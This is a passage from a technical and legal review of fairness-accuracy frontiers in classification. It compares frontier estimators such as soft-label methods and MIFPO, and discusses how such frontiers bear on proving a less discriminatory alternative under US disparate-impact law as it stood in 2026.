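The theory assumes that the soft labels are correct and that p varies smoothly within each group, with no clusters strictly between 0 and 1. The lender's three bands violate the second assumption, so the search would find only the two ends of the frontier. That does little harm here, because joining them with a straight line gives the correct frontier.

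Sharma and colleagues prove that the estimates of error and unfairness approach the true values as the number of soft labels grows. Their cautious bound requires about 860,000 soft labels in the second part alone to guarantee an error estimate within one percentage point with 95 per cent confidence. In practice far fewer are enough, since 10,000 labels already bring the standard error from the second part down to one point or less. The guarantee covers a λ fixed in advance, but the search uses the data to choose λ, so the guarantee does not extend to the whole curve, as the paper acknowledges. Choosing λ from a fixed list of values would solve this.

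They tested the method on three sources of soft labels:

- Artificial data with 100 normally distributed features, for which they could calculate p exactly.
- CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that about 50 people each had labelled. The share of people who chose a label served as p. One division of the images, such as animals and artefacts, served as the outcome and another as the group.
- Adult, with the probabilities from a logistic regression as soft labels.

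Averaged over five runs, the estimated frontier had lower errors than the reductions approach, OxonFair (a tool that adjusts cut-offs after training) and Fairret (a set of fairness penalties). This held for both selection rates and equal opportunity. The estimated frontier also varied least between runs.

On the artificial data, the soft labels are exact, so the distance between a method and the frontier is a real shortfall, apart from sampling error. On Adult, the distance also depends on the logistic regression that estimates the soft labels. If its probabilities are overconfident, every method will appear to fall short. If they are too coarse, the estimated frontier is too low, and the methods have more room for improvement than it suggests. Sharma and colleagues observe that many methods miss the estimated limit even without a fairness constraint and suggest overfitting as a reason, but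 overconfident soft labels would produce the same pattern.

A simple check could show whether the logistic regression is overconfident. At λ = 0, the estimated frontier gives the error rate implied by the regression's predicted probabilities. If the model is calibrated, its actual error rate on new people will match this estimate. If the actual rate is higher, the difference measures how overconfident the model is. The check does not detect coarse labels, because a coarse model can be perfectly calibrated.

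### Pairing people across groups

A fair representation recodes people's features so that the codes reveal little about their group, and others can then train classifiers on the codes. In *Efficient Fairness-Performance Pareto Front Computation*, Kozdoba, Perets and Mannor (2024) wanted to find out, without training a representation, how accurate the best classifier on such codes could be.

They prove that the best recoding needs to give each code to at most one type of person from each group, and that p is all that matters about a type. This reduces the problem to three steps, which they call MIFPO:

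1. Train a classifier for each group and calibrate it, so that its scores match observed frequencies.
2. Sort each group's scores into bins.
3. Find the way of pairing the bins across groups that gives the lowest error at the permitted level of unfairness.

If the codes may reveal nothing about the group, each code has to be equally common in both groups. For the lender, whose two groups are the same size, the best pairing is:

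| Group 1 | Group 0 | Share of each group | Average p | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Top | 25% | 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Top | Middle | 25% | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Middle | Bottom | 25% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Bottom | Bottom | 25% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The first row has the lower error because it pairs group 1's top band with group 0's top band instead of group 0's middle band, which raises the average p by 0.10. A classifier that accepts the first two codes and refuses the other two accepts group 1's top band and group 0's top two bands. This is the parity rule, and its accuracy of 0.6875 matches the average error of 0.3125.

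Kozdoba and colleagues prove that, for accuracy and selection rates, representations and classifiers have the same frontier. MIFPO should therefore agree with the estimator of Sharma and colleagues when both use the same probabilities. Yet Sharma and colleagues report that MIFPO gave lower errors than their own method in almost all cases, even with the same soft labels. They attribute this to MIFPO optimising a different objective and having no guarantee of finding the true frontier.

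The first part of that explanation is hard to reconcile with the proof, and the second would work in the opposite direction. MIFPO's solver may miss the best pairing, but that would make its reported error too high. Other explanations are more plausible. MIFPO optimises and reports its result on the same sample, so it can fit chance patterns in the data. It also rounds the scores to fit its bins. Finally, MIFPO allows lotteries, while the other estimator uses only deterministic cut-offs. Lotteries can help where scores cluster at certain values, as the soft labels in CIFAR-10H do because they are averages of about 50 judgements.

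Kozdoba and colleagues also used Adult, COMPAS and law school data to compare MIFPO with FairGBM, an in-processing version of gradient boosting, and with an ordinary boosted model whose cut-offs were moved to make it fairer. Across many settings, both were considerably less accurate on test data than MIFPO's frontier at the same gap. The paper concludes that existing methods leave room for improvement.

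The result for the moved cut-offs is surprising, because separate cut-offs on the true p are optimal for selection rates. Either the scores are poor, the cut-offs are badly placed, or the frontier is too optimistic. MIFPO calculates its accuracy from the probabilities of its own calibrated model, while the classifiers' accuracy is measured on real outcomes. Calibration reduces overconfidence but may not remove it on new data. Converting MIFPO's solution into cut-offs and measuring their accuracy on the test set would show how much of the difference is real.

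Kozdoba and colleagues also criticise both methods for producing no classifiers with a gap above 0.2. This objection is weaker because a classifier with a larger gap is useful only if it is also more accurate, and the full frontier ends at the gap of the most accurate rule.

### Two verdicts on Adult and COMPAS

On Adult and COMPAS, Wang and colleagues found existing methods close to the limit, but Kozdoba and colleagues found them well below it. The two studies used different fairness measures and mostly different methods, but their treatment of new data is probably more important. Wang and colleagues deliberately removed sampling error, while Kozdoba and colleagues tested classifiers on people who were not in the training data. Both findings can be right if most of the shortfall comes from estimating p from limited data. Cruz and Hardt's census experiments fit this explanation, since the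 differences between methods came mainly from the quality of their scores.

COMPAS may have too little data to show how far a trained frontier falls short. If 30 per cent of the 5,278 black and white defendants serve as test data, a measured accuracy of about 67 per cent has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points. A measured shortfall of 2 points could be due to chance, even if the estimated frontier were exactly right.

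## What does the missing guarantee mean for finding a less discriminatory alternative?

A lender or employer whose system disadvantages a group may have to answer the claim that another system would have served the same purpose with less disparity. Lawyers call this other system a less discriminatory alternative. In terms of accuracy and the selection-rate gap, such an alternative is at least as accurate as the contested rule and has a smaller gap. A trained frontier can prove that an alternative exists but not that none exists.

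### The legal test in 2026

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, which means discriminating intentionally or using a protected characteristic explicitly, from disparate impact, where a neutral practice harms one group more than another without good reason. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe how courts test for disparate impact under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers employment:

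1. The plaintiff shows that the practice leads to different outcomes for different groups, usually with statistics.
2. The employer shows that the practice serves an important business goal.
3. The plaintiff shows that the employer could have met this goal without undue hardship through a less discriminatory practice.

A plaintiff who fails at the third step loses the case.

Federal agencies are withdrawing from this doctrine. An April 2025 executive order made it policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" (quoted in Financial Services Perspectives). For credit, a new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule, effective 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for disparate-impact liability. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) explains that the old regulation prohibited practices with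 a disparate impact unless they met a legitimate business need that a less discriminatory alternative could not reasonably meet. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the new rule in court on 29 October, according to Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

For housing, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, according to Nixon Peabody's *HUD Rescinds Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026). The federal housing department, HUD (2026), proposed in January to remove its disparate impact regulations and leave interpretation to the courts. The proposal was still pending in late April, according to Lehman's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (2026). For employment, Congress wrote the disparate impact test into Title VII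 in 1991, so an agency cannot repeal it. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has sent the White House a plan to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

EU law has a comparable proportionality test. As Cen and colleagues summarise it, a measure that disadvantages a group must be appropriate and necessary, and the party defending it must show that there is no practicable alternative. At this step, American law instead requires the plaintiff to prove that an alternative exists. A trained frontier can help with that, but showing that no alternative is practicable is much harder to do by training models.

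### Existence and absence

Suppose the lender with three score bands is challenged over a rule that accepts the top two bands and, by lottery, half of the bottom band. This rule has an accuracy of 0.6375 and a gap of 0.125. The lender runs a training method to look for a better one and gets two classifiers, one that accepts everyone (accuracy 0.5625, no gap) and one that accepts the top two bands (accuracy 0.7125, gap 0.25). Neither qualifies as a less discriminatory alternative, because the first is less accurate than the contested rule and the second has a larger gap. Choosing between them at random doesn't help either, since an even mixture reproduces the contested rule.

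The parity rule is a less discriminatory alternative, with an accuracy of 0.6875 and no gap, though the lender might conclude that none exists. If a plaintiff's training run returned just this one classifier, that would be enough to prove that an alternative exists, whether or not the method had a guarantee.

Ruling out a less discriminatory alternative requires knowing the limit on what any classifier can do. Wilms and Heitz point out that frontiers over a restricted set of rules do not settle whether an alternative exists, and they offer the full frontier as an outer bound. If a contested system lies on the true full frontier, no alternative exists on the same features, though a plaintiff can still argue that the firm should have used others. An estimated frontier gives weaker evidence, because coarse estimates of p can wrongly clear a firm and overconfident ones can suggest alternatives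 that nobody could build.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) provides a statistical test of the hypothesis that no alternative exists. An algorithm counts as an alternative if it is at least as accurate for each group and at least as fair, with a strict improvement in one of these. Rejecting the hypothesis is evidence for an alternative, but failing to reject it may only mean that there is too little data.

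### Recognising an alternative

A classifier that scores better than the contested one may still not be a real alternative. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) consider what data a court would have. Repayment can take years to observe, and lenders observe it only for borrowers, so a court would have to measure accuracy on the data the firm used during development. It could measure disparity on the people who applied, because selection rates can be calculated without knowing who repaid.

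If no two applicants are identical, a plaintiff can always win on these measurements with a rule that accepts everyone in the development data who repaid, refuses everyone there who defaulted, and accepts every later applicant. This rule is perfectly accurate on the development data and has no disparity among later applicants, but it is useless to a lender. Laufer and colleagues see no clear line between this rule and ordinary machine learning, since a flexible neural network can also fit its training data perfectly.

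Their definition therefore concerns future performance. A model is a less discriminatory alternative if one can reasonably project that it will have

- accuracy at least as high as the original model's, and
- a significantly smaller disparity in selection rates.

For two models from the same class, such as two decision trees of limited depth, measurements on representative data give a reasonable projection of performance on new data. Comparing a logistic regression with a large neural network takes judgement, because the network is more likely to have overfitted and the court has no fresh data to test for this. Laufer and colleagues do not give a general procedure for such cases.

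They also leave open which data the court should use. Suppose a firm chose between two models that looked equally good before deployment, and data from later applicants show that the other model has less disparity. If the court used the later data, it would hold the firm liable for something the firm could not have known, but if it ignored them, the model with more disparity would stay in use. Laufer and colleagues favour using the earlier data to judge past conduct and all the data to decide what the firm should do next.

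### Do alternatives usually exist?

A firm might argue that disparity is unavoidable because base rates differ between groups. Laufer and colleagues answer this with a theorem. They define utility as the true positive rate minus λ times the false positive rate, where λ is now the relative cost of a false positive. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a classifier has an alternative with no disparity and at least the same utility exactly when its own utility is no higher than

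U* = 1 − min[n₁/n₊, λn₂/n₋] · (BR₁ − BR₂).

Here n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with good and bad outcomes, and BR₁ and BR₂ are the base rates.

For the lender, the limit corresponds to an accuracy of 93.75 per cent. The base rates differ by 12.5 percentage points, so a perfect predictor could equalise selection rates by changing the decisions for 12.5 per cent of one group, or 6.25 per cent of all applicants. The lender's most accurate rule has an accuracy of 71.25 per cent, which is below this limit, so the theorem implies that an equally accurate rule with no gap exists. But the best rule with no gap that uses the lender's features has an accuracy of only 68.75 per cent.

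The two results are compatible because the theorem allows rules that require knowing each person's outcome in advance. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonable model cannot reach every point the theorem allows. The theorem therefore rebuts a defence based only on different base rates, but not one based on the full frontier for the firm's features.

### Searching for one

Another defence is that the search is too hard. Laufer and colleagues prove that finding an alternative is NP-complete even for a firm that knows the whole population, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. With deterministic rules, accepting a type of applicant adds a fixed positive or negative amount to the disparity. Finding a set of types whose amounts cancel exactly is a hard problem called subset sum. If the firm could use lotteries, the search could be solved efficiently as a linear programme.

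Laufer and colleagues argue that this hardness matters little in practice, because a firm can efficiently get close to the smallest possible disparity. Their appendix defines "close" as a ratio between two disparities, which would not help in the hard cases, where the only improvement is a disparity of exactly zero. Requiring a fixed minimum reduction, such as one percentage point, does make the search efficient. But this assumes that the firm knows the population, and they stress that the result does not carry over to learning from a sample.

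They also tested a very simple search. It retrains the same kind of model up to 100 times, on resampled data or with a different random seed, and keeps the one with the least disparity on separate evaluation data. The finished models do not use the protected attribute. On Adult, the selected model differed from the average candidate as follows on test data:

| Model and search | Disparity | Utility |
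|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, resampling | −0.045 | −0.011 |
| Logistic regression, resampling | −0.017 | −0.019 |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.006 | +0.013 |
| Random forest, resampling | −0.010 | +0.012 |

All the reductions in disparity were statistically significant. The random forests also gained utility, so the search found alternatives there without any fairness term in training. However, a reduction of one percentage point or less may be too small for a court to care about. The logistic regression and the tree lost utility, though the tree's loss was not significant. On German credit, which has far fewer people and little disparity to begin with, no change was significant.

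The search often missed the candidate with the lowest disparity on test data. It selected that candidate in 30 to 73 per cent of repetitions on Adult and in fewer than 2 per cent on German credit. Laufer and colleagues therefore advise against punishing firms for rejecting a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory.

### Extrapolating from small models

A plaintiff usually lacks the data and computing power to train a model like the firm's. Cen and colleagues propose estimating the frontier for large models from small ones, as AI developers do when they use scaling laws to predict a large model's loss. The plaintiff needs test data, a small sample of the training data, the size of the contested model and the amount of data behind it. The procedure has four steps:

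1. Train small models with different fairness penalties and trace the frontier of their results.
2. If the budget allows, repeat this with other model sizes and amounts of data.
3. Fit the formula loss = C₁ + C₂/N^C₃ + C₂/D^C₄ + s(gap), where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training examples and s is a curve with three more constants.
4. Insert the contested model's N and D, and read off how much smaller the gap could be at the same loss.

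In this formula, a larger model or more data moves the whole frontier down without changing its shape. Cen and colleagues derive the shape for a population in which the features are independent of group membership, and group membership shifts everyone's score by the same amount. They also assume that the best models fit equally well at every level of fairness.

Cen and colleagues tested the formula on 10,000 artificial cases with 20 features that were not independent of the group. For each model size, they used 100 penalty weights and three training runs per weight, with the amount of data fixed. With one set of constants, the formula matched the frontiers for different model sizes well but not perfectly, and other sets also fit. These experiments do not show how often the method would wrongly find an alternative or miss one. Cen and colleagues leave confidence intervals and tests on real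 data to future work.

They describe the method as conservative, meaning that a model is at least as far from the frontier as the estimate suggests, because trained models can only fall short of the true frontier and because their theorem gives an upper bound on the loss. But neither reason protects against a bad extrapolation. They say that seven small models could be enough, yet a formula with seven free constants can fit seven points closely even if it predicts large models badly. They also suggest choosing a curve that lies below all the observed points, which could place the frontier beyond what any model can reach.

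The method is also limited because it compares prediction loss with the gap in average predicted probabilities, and a model can improve on both without changing any decision. Cen and colleagues do not know whether courts would accept such evidence as proof, but suggest it could at least support a request for access to the firm's model and data.

### Group-specific cut-offs

The parity rule that beat the lender's contested rule uses a different cut-off for each group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars American employers from using different cut-off scores on hiring tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The law is less clear in other settings. Cen and colleagues note that some people would treat any algorithm that uses a protected attribute as an input as disparate treatment.

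If the lender may use only the band, the contested rule is the most accurate one possible at its gap, and no alternative exists. A group-blind system can therefore fall short of the full frontier even when no lawful rule is better, so the fair comparison is with the group-blind frontier.

But group-blind training can imitate separate cut-offs, as PF-SMG did on Adult. Wilms and Heitz ask whether a classifier that does this should count as discriminatory if explicit cut-offs do, and what this would mean for the distinction between direct and indirect discrimination.

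One argument for treating group-aware and group-blind rules alike is that both can reach the same decisions by relying on group membership, which the best group-blind rule guesses. If the lender's district fully reveals the group and doesn't otherwise help predict repayment, using it amounts to using the group. A law that forbade only explicit use of the group would encourage firms to hide what they do. It would also favour group-blind rules, which can harm members of the disadvantaged group who resemble the other group. Treating the two kinds of rule alike could mean allowing both or forbidding both, and forbidding both would put much of fairness training at risk.

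The main argument for treating them differently is that a group-blind rule gives two people with the same features the same chance of a loan, whatever their group, while the lender's parity rule does not.

The disparate-impact test also needs a distinction like this. Under the test, employers are supposed to prefer the practice with less disparity, and if choosing a neutral practice for that reason were itself disparate treatment, they would have to break the law to comply. Cen and colleagues mention employers' fear of reverse discrimination lawsuits since *Ricci v. DeStefano*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded a promotion exam because of its racial disparities. The Federal Trade Commission sees the conflict as a reason to give up the test. It argues that disparate-impact cases effectively require companies to make decisions based on race, according to Law360's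 *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

A court could also look at how the classifier was produced. Laufer and colleagues train models only to predict the outcome and consider group disparities afterwards, whereas a fairness penalty can reward a model for detecting the group. The difference is only one of degree, because a search through enough models could also select one that relies on a proxy for the group. A more direct check would be to test whether a feature changes decisions without improving the prediction, as the lender's district does.
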